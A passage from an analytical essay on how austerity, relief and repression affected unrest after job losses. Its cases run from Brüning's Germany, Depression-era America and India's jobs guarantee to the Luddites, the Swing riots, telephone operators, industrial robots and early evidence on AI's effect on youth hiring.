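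Governments often cut spending when the economy is at its worst, so a slump could cause both the cuts and the unrest. To isolate the effect of the cuts, Ponticelli and Voth used the budgets of neighbouring countries, which governments tend to copy. When neighbours' spending fell by one per cent of output, a country's own spending fell by about half a per cent the next year. A neighbour's budget should affect protests at home only through the home government's budget. Because unrest can also spread across borders, Ponticelli and Voth left out neighbours that had any, and they allowed for neighbours' economic growth.

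By this method, a cut of 2.5 per cent of output adds 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, ten times as many as in the ordinary comparison. Ponticelli and Voth suggest that the ordinary comparison hides part of the effect because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The estimate is also very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.2, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

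The link between cuts and unrest appeared only in full democracies, where a cut of 2.5 per cent of output went with 0.18 extra incidents per 10 million people. The data include far fewer years under less democratic governments, and the confidence interval for those governments runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so the effect could be as large as in democracies. The link may also be missing because these governments banned or crushed protests, or because foreign newspapers missed them.

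Protests can begin before anyone has lost money. In France in 1995, most of the protests against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's plan to cut the deficit came soon after he presented it to parliament. Italians protested in the autumn of 1994 against pension cuts that were not due until the following year. People know who proposed a budget and when, which was not true of Russia's unpaid wages.

### Brüning's cuts and the Nazi vote

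Heinrich Brüning, German chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, used emergency decrees to raise taxes and cut spending, including civil servants' pay and relief for the unemployed. He hoped visible suffering would persuade other countries to end the reparations Germany owed for the First World War. Between 1930 and 1932 national government spending fell by 14 per cent after adjusting for falling prices. Output fell by about 15 per cent, so Ponticelli and Voth's measure would barely show the cuts, even though Germans lost pay, benefits and services.

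Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, compared spending in 98 cities and taxes in about 1,000 districts with the Nazi vote in the four elections from September 1930 to March 1933. The Nazi vote rose more where cities cut more, especially on health and welfare, and where average tax rates rose more. According to an earlier draft, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2017), *Austerity and the rise of the Nazi party*, a one-standard-deviation increase in austerity added two to five percentage points to the Nazi vote. The failure of the Danatbank added about three points in cities exposed to the bank.

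The cities with the weakest economies might have cut spending most, in which case the slump rather than the cuts would explain the votes. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues allowed for local unemployment and housebuilding, their measure of economic activity. They also estimated the effect of the cuts from the share of each city's 1929 budget that came from national transfers. When Brüning cut transfers everywhere, the cities that had relied on them most had to cut most, whatever their own politicians wanted. The effect estimated this way was about 15 per cent larger than in the simple comparison. Reliance on transfers was unrelated to religion, unemployment or housebuilding, though it could still reflect something they did not measure.

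They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. The Nazis again gained more on the side with more austerity. Austerity was measured as income tax paid minus state spending. Tax payments depend on incomes as well as tax rates, so this test does not completely isolate the effect of policy. But the four methods give similar results, and it is hard to see how a worse local slump could explain all of them.

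It is less clear why cuts helped the Nazis. Death rates were higher in cities that cut health spending more, and allowing for deaths reduced the estimated effect of those cuts on the Nazi vote by a third. But German death rates began to rise quickly only after 1932, when the Nazis were already the largest party. Austerity took votes mainly from Brüning's own Centre Party, and higher taxes had more effect in districts with many farmers, self-employed people and civil servants. This fits the evidence that the Nazis did best among people who were losing income but still had work.

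The study can't explain the first Nazi breakthrough in September 1930, only two months after the first emergency decree. The earlier draft suggested that with milder austerity the Nazis might have struggled to form a majority in March 1933, but Hitler was already chancellor by then, and losing a few points of the vote might not have stopped him. Those points would have mattered more in July 1932, when the size of the Nazi vote made him a candidate for chancellor. Historians also disagree about whether Brüning had much choice, since Germany could no longer borrow abroad.

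### Relief in the United States in the 1930s

At first the US federal government did very little for the unemployed. Cities, states and charities were responsible for relief, and they soon ran short of money. The Communist Party organised Unemployed Councils, which held rallies, besieged relief offices and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. In August 1931 Chicago police shot dead three Black men in a crowd that was resisting an eviction, and the mayor suspended evictions for a time.

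On 7 March 1932 several thousand unemployed workers joined the Ford Hunger March to the company's River Rouge plant, near Detroit, to demand jobs and relief. Police and company guards opened fire on the marchers, killing four people, and a fifth died later. That summer about 20,000 veterans of the First World War, known as the Bonus Army, camped in Washington and asked Congress for immediate payment of a bonus due in 1945. The Senate refused. On 28 July police killed two veterans, and President Herbert Hoover sent in the army, which drove the veterans out with tear gas and tanks while their main camp burned.

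Franklin Roosevelt replaced Hoover in March 1933. When a smaller group of veterans came to Washington that May, his government gave them food and a campsite and offered them places in a public works programme, which most accepted. Between 1932 and 1934, relief spending in 114 large cities rose from $7.42 to $19.70 per person in 1935 prices, and the federal government's share rose from 2 to 79 per cent, according to Johnson, Kantor and Fishback (2007) in *Striking at the Roots of Crime*. Even so, a typical family on relief received at most 42 per cent of a manufacturing wage.

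The order of events doesn't fit well with the claim that relief saved American democracy. The country had already got through three years of rising unemployment with scattered unrest and almost no federal help. Strikes became larger after relief expanded, and several people died in citywide strikes in San Francisco and Minneapolis in 1934. Most of those strikers had jobs and wanted employers to recognise their unions, so relief for the unemployed could hardly have satisfied them.

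Johnson and colleagues provide better evidence, but on crime rather than protest. They followed 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940 and allowed for employment, retail sales, police spending and each city's own trend. When relief spending rose by 10 per cent, property crime fell by about 1.5 per cent. On their estimate, the increase in relief spending from $7.42 to $19.70 would have prevented about 167 property crimes a year per 100,000 people. Preventing one crime cost about $7,400 in 1935 prices, so relief was an expensive way to fight crime if it had no other benefits.

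Officials may have sent more relief money to cities with more crime, which would hide some of its effect. Johnson and colleagues tried to isolate changes in relief unrelated to crime, using cities' past loyalty to the Democratic Party and months of extreme rain that halted outdoor projects. The estimated effect on property crime was then somewhat larger, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

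Work relief reduced property crime about 2.6 times as much per dollar as direct payments did. Johnson and colleagues attribute this partly to workers having less free time, which seems to conflict with the Brazilian evidence that insurance payments reduced crime even though people stayed idle for longer. The difference may instead reflect who received each kind of relief. Able-bodied men generally couldn't get direct relief in the 1930s, and much of it went to widows, the old and the blind, who would have committed few crimes anyway.

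### India's jobs guarantee

India introduced work relief during an armed revolt. Maoist rebels, also called Naxalites, have fought the Indian state since 1967, mainly in poor districts in the east. In 2006 the government began to guarantee rural households 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage, starting in 200 of the poorest districts and covering all of rural India by April 2008.

The economist Thiemo Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* reports that before the scheme began, a poor monsoon lowered farm wages, and violence by the Maoists and other armed groups increased. Once the scheme was running, neither wages nor violence depended on the rains. Villagers used it more when rain was scarce, so it acted as insurance, and by supporting wages it also helped people who never joined. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* puts the reduction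 in conflict at 30 to 50 per cent, starting about two years after the scheme began.

In the short run, the scheme seems to have increased violence. In *Guns and butter?*, Khanna and Zimmermann compared districts just poor enough to receive it early with districts that narrowly missed out. They estimate it led to about 370 more incidents and 900 more deaths in the following year. The police started more of the attacks, and most of the extra casualties were rebels. Khanna and Zimmermann think villagers who expected to benefit gave the police more information. The rebels also attacked more civilians, perhaps to punish informers.

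Many households received little work or pay at first, so the early effect probably came from the promise of help. Khanna and Zimmermann also cite research that found a long-run fall in Maoist violence mainly in Andhra Pradesh, a state that ran the scheme well. Sustainable Security's *Development for Peace* (2017) describes how India was strengthening its security forces at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the overall decline was due to jobs. This is less of a problem for Fetzer's result, because more police would not obviously break the link between rainfall and violence.

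Relief may affect protest and armed violence differently. *Can social assistance reduce violent conflict and civil unrest?*, a study of a large public works programme in Ethiopia, found that the programme almost halved the likelihood of civil unrest but did not change the risk of violent events. The effect on unrest was strongest between 2014 and 2018, when protests spread through the country's two most populous regions.

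### The United States in 2020

The American response to the pandemic was far larger and faster than anything in the 1930s. Within weeks of the first mass layoffs, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended them to the self-employed and sent most adults $1,200. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of the workers eligible for regular benefits could receive more than they had earned at work. Many people waited weeks for their money because state offices could not keep up. Poverty still fell in 2020 on the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts these payments.

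No large movement of the unemployed appeared. The protests most closely connected with lost work were against the lockdowns. The protesters, who were few compared with the number of people out of work, blamed state governors for closing businesses. Some of those who entered Michigan's state capitol in April carried rifles.

The protests over George Floyd's killing were much larger, but the protesters demanded changes to policing. Similar protests had followed police killings when unemployment was much lower. Polls suggested at least 15 million people took part. More than 93 per cent of the events were peaceful, according to ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, although some cities had serious riots. The protests had shrunk by late July, when unemployment was still above 10 per cent, and grew again in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in August after police shot Jacob Blake.

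If layoffs left more people free to protest, generous benefits would not have prevented that, since nobody lost benefits by marching. School closures and months of isolation could also have increased turnout. The timing of the protests is not enough to separate these influences, and shows only that the protests did not rise and fall with unemployment.

The expiry of the $600 supplement at the end of July partly tested whether relief had kept people calm. It cut the incomes of more than 20 million people at once, but no wave of protest over benefits followed. Many families had savings from the earlier payments, employers were still recalling workers, and a presidential election was three months away. The episode is therefore consistent with relief preventing unrest, but it can't show that there would have been unrest without it.

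### When relief pays for protest

In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the American scholars Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief because the poor cause trouble, and cut it back once calm returns. If they are right, the places with the most relief will often be those that had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make relief look useless or even harmful. Protesters like those in the Unemployed Councils would also deserve some of the credit for generous relief.

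Relief can also help people organise. The Unemployed Councils attracted members partly by winning payments for them at relief offices. Later in the 1930s, federal work projects brought unemployed people together under a single employer, and a national organisation, the Workers Alliance, led strikes for higher relief wages. In the 1960s, federal anti-poverty programmes paid for community workers and lawyers, some of whom helped poor families claim welfare and protest when officials refused it.

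Piven and Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that this kind of organisation eventually weakened protest, because leaders of the unemployed turned from disruption to lobbying and officials had less reason to make concessions once the disruption stopped. Argentina's piqueteros kept up the disruption for longer, perhaps because it still won them places on a small work programme. They had less to gain from blocking roads under the much larger Plan Jefes, which had published rules.

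The rules for distributing relief may therefore matter as much as the amount. Suppose a government has 10,000 relief places for 100,000 unemployed people. If it allocates them by lottery, protesting won't help anyone get one. If officials give places to groups that cause trouble, 500 people who block a road can expect to get places that would otherwise have gone to people who stayed at home, so they have a reason to organise too.

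### When force works and when it backfires

Force can frighten protesters, but it also creates a new grievance, and people usually know whom to blame for it. Suppose 10,000 people are protesting in a city of 500,000, and a violent crackdown scares 6,000 of them into staying at home. If it also angers 2 per cent of the other residents enough to join, the protest gains nearly 10,000 people and grows. If it angers only 0.5 per cent, the protest gains about 2,500 and shrinks. Governments therefore take less risk when they suppress a small, isolated group than when they suppress one that has the public's sympathy.

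Several of the earlier cases fit this reasoning. The arrests in Liaoyang hit only a few organisers, and most people elsewhere in China heard little about them. De la Rúa aimed his state of siege at looters, but it brought many other Argentines onto the streets. Jakarta's worst riots followed the shootings at Trisakti University. The crackdown on the Bonus Army ended the protest in Washington but embarrassed Hoover in the year of an election he would probably have lost anyway.

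In a 2007 review, the political scientist Christian Davenport reported that studies of many countries had variously found that repression increased dissent, reduced it or made no difference. Mark Lichbach, another political scientist, had argued in 1987 that consistency matters, because a government that switches between concessions and force encourages people to keep testing it. The violence in Germany after the government lifted its short ban on the SA is only weak support for Lichbach's argument, because that summer's election campaign may also have contributed to it.

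Force also depends on people willing to use it. Suharto had a large army, but it let students occupy parliament in the last days of his rule. A government that has lost its allies may be unable to suppress a protest it could easily have stopped a year earlier.

### Which conditions seem to decide

The next table compares seven episodes by how governments responded.

| Episode | Help for people who lost income | Use of force | What followed |
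|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1930–1932 | Cuts in benefits, services and public pay | Ban on the SA, soon lifted | Street fighting, dictatorship in 1933 |
| Argentina, 2001 | Cuts in pay and pensions, a small work programme | State of siege, police killings | Resignation of the president |
| United States, 1930–1932 | Little, and mostly local | Police shootings, army against veterans | Scattered unrest, a new president by election |
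| Russia, 1990s | Very little, wages often unpaid | Little against workers | Few protests for the size of the losses |
| South Korea, 1998 | Wider insurance and public jobs | Riot police, then mediation | Strikes, a labour pact |
| China, 1998–2003 | Allowances and buyouts, often incomplete | Arrests of organisers | Many local protests, no national movement |
| United States, 2020 | Often more than the lost pay | Widespread, but against protests over policing | No large movement of the unemployed |

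Lack of relief was not enough to bring down a government. Russians and Americans went years with very little help, and neither country had a revolt of the unemployed. The German and Argentine governments went further and took money away by decree, so everyone knew when it had happened and who was responsible. Both countries also had a large opposition ready to take power and a head of government without a majority in parliament. Hoover's opponents were just as ready, but they could wait for an election in November 1932, whereas de la Rúa's term had two more years to run.

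The government's response therefore seems to matter a great deal when two shocks are of similar size, but the evidence can't show that it matters more than the job losses themselves. The response also depends partly on the shock, because a slump that destroys a government's credit can leave it unable to pay for relief just when the most people need it. Germany in 1931 and Argentina in 2001 cut spending in the middle of a slump largely because lenders had stopped lending to them, while the United States in 2020 could borrow trillions of dollars cheaply in its own currency.

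## Job losses blamed on machines

In most of the cases so far, people who lost work had to decide which government, bank or foreign competitor was responsible. A machine that does someone's job is easier to blame, and a few people may be able to reach it and destroy it. English workers attacked machines in the 1810s and again in 1830. American telephone operators replaced by machines between the world wars did not revolt, nor did factory workers replaced by industrial robots from the 1990s.

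### The Luddites, 1811 to 1817

The Luddites were English textile workers, many of them skilled men, who broke machines in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. War with France had closed export markets, bread was expensive, trade unions were illegal and hardly any workers could vote.

Not all Luddites opposed new machines. The Nottinghamshire knitters smashed stocking frames, a type of machine more than two centuries old, because employers used them to make shoddy stockings, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut piece rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, objected to shearing frames because the machines could replace them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power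 looms and also rioted over food prices.

The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. That April, guards killed two men who were attacking a Yorkshire mill, and Luddites later shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Attacks continued on a smaller scale until a final round of trials and executions in 1817. Some knitters had won better rates for a time, but the croppers' trade disappeared within a generation.

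### Threshing machines and winter work

In 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages and broke threshing machines. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", another invented leader. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied how far the machines were to blame. They call the riots the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties between 1830 and 1832. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830, so most incidents took other forms, often arson.

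Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers did it by hand with a flail, and the work provided up to half of their income in winter, when farms had little other work. One landowner near Canterbury said the barns in his parish, which had no machines, employed at least fifteen men until May. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. Women and boys could operate the machines, so the machines created few new jobs for the men they replaced.

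The effect on unemployment looks small. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures are probably increases from summer to winter, since the average winter rate in their data is 12.8 per cent. Either way, the gap is about two percentage points. But the figures date from 1834, after rioters had destroyed many machines, and they don't show how much pay had fallen for men who still had some work.

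### Counting machines and riots by parish

Nobody kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, usually because a farm with a machine was for sale or to let. They added machines described in government-sponsored surveys of farming. They took their data on riots from a database compiled from court records and newspapers. Of the 9,674 parishes they covered, about 5 per cent had a recorded machine and 14 per cent had at least one riot.

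The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in the rest. Much of the evidence on both machines and riots came from newspapers, so parishes near a newspaper office could appear to have more of both. Caprettini and Voth adjusted for distance to the nearest town with a newspaper, as well as for population density, the share of people working in farming and distance from Elham in Kent, where they place the first riots. After these adjustments, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

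This comparison could still mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to isolate the effect of the machines. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and in Britain it was hard to grow on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and about 0.2 fewer riots per parish.

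Soil differences can isolate the effect of machines on riots only if soil affected riots through machines alone. Parishes with heavy and light soils had similar population densities, shares of farm workers and spending on poor relief. They also had similar levels of unrest before 1830. But light soils could still have affected riots in another way, for example if wheat farms hired more men by the day.

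This method gives an estimate of about 6.4 riots per extra machine (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 3 to 10), which is too high to be the effect of a single machine. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused some 3,800 riots, more than the total recorded. The estimate is probably too high because most machines were never advertised and so are missing from the data. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. If the data include only about one machine in nine, each machine caused closer to 0.7 riots. That is still a large effect, though its exact size is much less certain than the finding that machines caused unrest.

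A poor harvest, bad weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the riots. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared them to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Machines had been spreading for decades, and faster after 1810, so they help explain where the riots happened more than why they began in August 1830.

### Other jobs and common land

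Caprettini and Voth also split the parishes into two halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. A labourer there could more easily leave for a town when a machine took his winter work, so the job-finding rate in the earlier unemployment formula was higher.

The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Many labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and enclosure left them with only their wages. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method works poorly in the smaller samples. Wages near the manufacturing towns may also have been higher to begin with.

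### What followed the riots

The army ended the riots, in which the rioters had killed nobody. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of these and transported nearly 500 people to Australia.

The labourers had some success against the machines. Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), concluded that many farmers in the south gave up their threshing machines for years. An earlier draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting grew more slowly for decades in areas with riots, but the published article does not repeat this.

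The riots also affected national politics. The Duke of Wellington's government, which opposed any reform of Parliament, fell in November 1830 while the riots were still going on. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year. The middle class gained more from the fear of revolution than the farm labourers who had rioted. The Act gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to farm labourers, most of whom had to wait until 1884, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

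### Telephone operators

Before telephone users could dial numbers themselves, they asked an operator, nearly always a young woman, to connect the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 per cent of working young, white, American-born women were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, was soon the largest employer in the United States, and about half its staff were operators.

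AT&T began to install dial telephones in 1919. A city's switch to dial, known as a cutover, took only a few minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company records and newspapers to date the cutovers. It focuses on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after a cutover.

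To find out what happened to the women who lost these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross traced more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used family trees that people had posted on a genealogy website. They compared each operator with working women of a similar age and background from the same neighbourhood. The next table shows the effect of a cutover.

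| Group | Outcome | Effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing operators | Still an operator at the next census | −8.7 | −11.2 to −6.2 |
| Existing operators over 25 | Still in work at the next census | −6.6 | −10.7 to −2.5 |
| Existing operators still in work | Had moved to a lower-paying occupation | +10.5 | 7.0 to 14.0 |
| Later young women | Working as an operator | −0.7 | −0.8 to −0.6 |
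| Later young women | In any work | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.9 |

The effect on existing operators seems small given that most jobs in the occupation disappeared, but most of these women would have left within ten years anyway. Those who had made a career of the work suffered most. In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 women who had lost their jobs in two cities were working a year later, 18 of them for the telephone company again. Many of the 51 had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

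Women who entered the labour market after a cutover to mechanical switching found other work, mainly as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Wages in these jobs did not clearly fall. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired, since most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries locally before. The confidence interval for young women's employment is slightly too wide to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. In cities where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after a cutover.

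### Why the operators did not revolt

Telephone operators were able to act together. In April 1919 about 8,000 of them went on strike in New England, according to WGBH's *The More Things Change* (2016). Their union's newspaper, *The Electrical Worker* (2025), recounts that they stopped telephone service across the region for five days and won a pay rise. Their demands were about pay, working hours and the right to organise, not machines.

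By the time of most cutovers, the operators had lost much of this strength. A second New England strike failed in 1923. Simons (1923) reported in *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine*, written for a communist newspaper, that many Boston operators stayed at work because of a quarrel within the union. Company-run unions replaced the independent ones in the early 1920s. The independent union had also told its members that they would be needed for at least another generation, according to the blog Through the Hourglass.

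For the country as a whole, that promise broadly held. AT&T took until 1978 to convert its last exchange. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains that nearly everything else in the business depended on how operators connected calls, and that dial equipment paid for itself only in larger markets. Demand for telephones was also growing. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) reports that the number of operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 at mid-century, then fell to 40,000 by 1984.

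High turnover also made it easier to avoid dismissals. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, and an exchange needed two or three years to prepare for a cutover. At 40 per cent a year, only 22 of every 100 operators would remain after three years. A company that filled the gaps with temporary staff could in principle have removed nearly 80 per cent of its permanent operators without dismissing anyone. The women who stayed longest had the most to lose, but there were few of them in any one city.

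Accounts differ on whether the operators lost their jobs because of their militancy. The history website Mass Moments links AT&T's decision to automate to the 1919 strike, while Price attributes it mainly to rising wages during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that a city's population predicted cutovers far better than anything else. But cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a cutover by 1940, so the strike may have had some influence.

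The best-known political protest against dial telephones came from their users. In 1930 the US Senate voted to remove its new dial telephones, partly because senators resented doing the operator's job. Congress later held hearings on whether machines were causing unemployment, but there is no record of operators attacking the equipment.

### Industrial robots and votes

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble, mostly in car and electronics factories. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. The United States added about that many robots between 1993 and 2007, so the national loss was small and slow but, like the losses from Chinese imports, it was concentrated in particular places.

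In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined how robots affected votes in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used age, sex, education and region to predict which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread, because robots may have affected which job a person has now. Someone who now drives a taxi, for example, may have lost a factory job to a robot. They then combined these predictions with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots.

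People more exposed on this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties. Their support for the radical left was also higher, but by much less. The radical-right parties mostly campaigned against immigration and open borders rather than robots, so a worker could lose out to a machine and vote for a party that blamed someone else. But the measure is a prediction, so it can't show whether a particular voter had lost a job or even knew about the threat.

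In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen similarly found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 rose more in US local labour markets where robots had spread more, after allowing for trade and other influences. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election.

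The research on Chinese imports reached the same conclusion about the same three states. Both calculations can be right, because Trump won those states by only about 78,000 votes combined, and any influence that shifted the margin by that much could have decided the result.

### Robots and deaths

In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani studied how robots affected deaths in American local labour markets between 1993 and 2007. One more robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, an increase of between 1 and 2 per cent, and about four per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses and suicides accounted for some of the extra deaths. Homicides also rose in some groups, but the study did not look at political violence.

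Among middle-aged men, robots had less effect on overdoses and suicides in states with more generous unemployment insurance and public health insurance. This fits the Brazilian evidence that insurance payments reduced crime after layoffs, but it is weaker than that evidence because generous states also differ in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots also had more effect on overdoses in states with low minimum wages and laws that restrict unions, which are often the states with less generous benefits.

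### Comparing the four cases

| Episode | Speed | Could workers reach the machines? | Other work | Vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1817 | Years, during a trade slump | Yes, in workshops and small mills | Scarce | Almost none | Machine-breaking, troops, executions |
| Captain Swing, 1830–1832 | Decades, but with most winter work at stake | Yes, in barns and fields | Scarce far from manufacturing towns | None for labourers | Arson, machine-breaking, political reform |
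| Telephone operators, 1919–1940 | Minutes in a city, decades nationally | Only inside company buildings | Usually available | Yes, from age 21 | No revolt |
| Industrial robots, from the 1990s | Decades | Only inside factories | Often at lower pay | Yes | Radical-right votes, some extra deaths |

The violent and quiet cases differed much more in the share of local work at risk than in speed. Threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, while a city's cutover to dial telephones removed about 2 per cent of young women's jobs. Caprettini and Voth describe the threshing machine as a rapid shock and the loss of telephone operators' jobs as gradual, while Feigenbaum and Gross stress how abruptly each city lost its operators. Both descriptions are fair, because operators' jobs disappeared abruptly in each city but gradually across the country.

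Seeing that a machine had replaced workers was not enough to provoke an attack either. Anyone with a dial telephone could see what had replaced the operator, but the switching equipment was in a guarded building owned by a national company. Threshing machines stood in the open and belonged to farmers whom the labourers knew by name, and breaking one could bring back some of the labourers' work that same winter.

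The right to vote fits the pattern across the four cases, since the people who broke machines lacked it and the others mostly had it. But no farm labourers had the vote in 1830, so it can't explain why they rioted in some parishes and not in others. The evidence on whether other jobs were available is better because it comes from comparing places within one country. But operators in the cities worst hit by the Depression had few other jobs to go to, and no revolt is on record there.

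## What the record implies for job losses from AI

Threshing machines and dial telephones each replaced one kind of work, whereas generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code on request, can do parts of many kinds of office work at once. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) puts the length of such tasks at about 15 minutes in February 2025. Even so, no country had recorded mass unemployment from AI by late 2026. The clearest changes so far are in how many young people employers hire.

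### Young workers and hiring

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or help with. Employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

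Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in jobs more exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in less exposed jobs. The exposed group was therefore 19 per cent smaller than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The next table compares these figures with similar ones from France and Canada.

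| Young workers | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, 21–29 | Endings of permanent contracts, same period | −23% | −6% |
| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, mid-2022 to mid-2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

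The French figures come from a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. They amount to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in exposed occupations. But young people already in such jobs left them less often. *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' October 2026 summary of the study, also reports that total employment at firms using AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere.

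In Canada, hiring fell more in the jobs that AI was least likely to affect. A Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Tahsin Mehdi, one of its authors, pointed to American tariffs, rapid population growth and over-hiring of programmers during the pandemic. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had found it increasingly hard to get work compared with other unemployed people, although workers in exposed jobs were no more likely to lose or leave them.

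AI probably explains part of the American gap, but nobody has established how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, adjusting for education shrinks the gap, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Other evidence suggests AI did play a role. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than help with them.

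General unemployment figures show little new. In the euro area, the rate for people aged 25 to 29 was 8.9 per cent in early 2023 and 9.0 per cent in early 2026, according to the ECB (2026). Statistics Canada (2026) reported that Canadian youth unemployment reached 14.6 per cent in September 2025, the highest since 2010 outside the pandemic, and was still above 14 per cent the following February. Mehdi's study suggests that AI is not the main reason for the high Canadian rate.

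These changes are too small to count as a job-loss shock. Most are not displacement either, because the people affected never had the jobs.

### Forecasts, and what a recession could change

Expert forecasts are so far apart that they give little guidance. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would take over only about 5 per cent of work tasks within ten years. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. A rise from about 4 per cent to 20 per cent over five years would be about as fast as Finland's in the early 1990s. A rise that large in one year would be far faster than Germany's after 1929. Amadori and colleagues describe a similar spread, from partial automation to near-complete replacement,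 among people who expect AI to replace workers without ending the economy as we know it.

Some forecasts estimate how much work AI could do, which is easy to misread as how many jobs will be lost. At a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale, a speaker who called a possible AI job shock a major political risk cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that machines could take over 17 to 30 per cent of human work. Suppose AI does a quarter of the work of a firm's 20 accountants. Fifteen could then produce what 20 did before, but if lower prices raise demand for accounting by a third, the firm still needs all 20.

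About 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years (Genre and Parpais). The Banque de France (2026) found that euro area manufacturers and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, but this may only be because growing firms invest more in AI.
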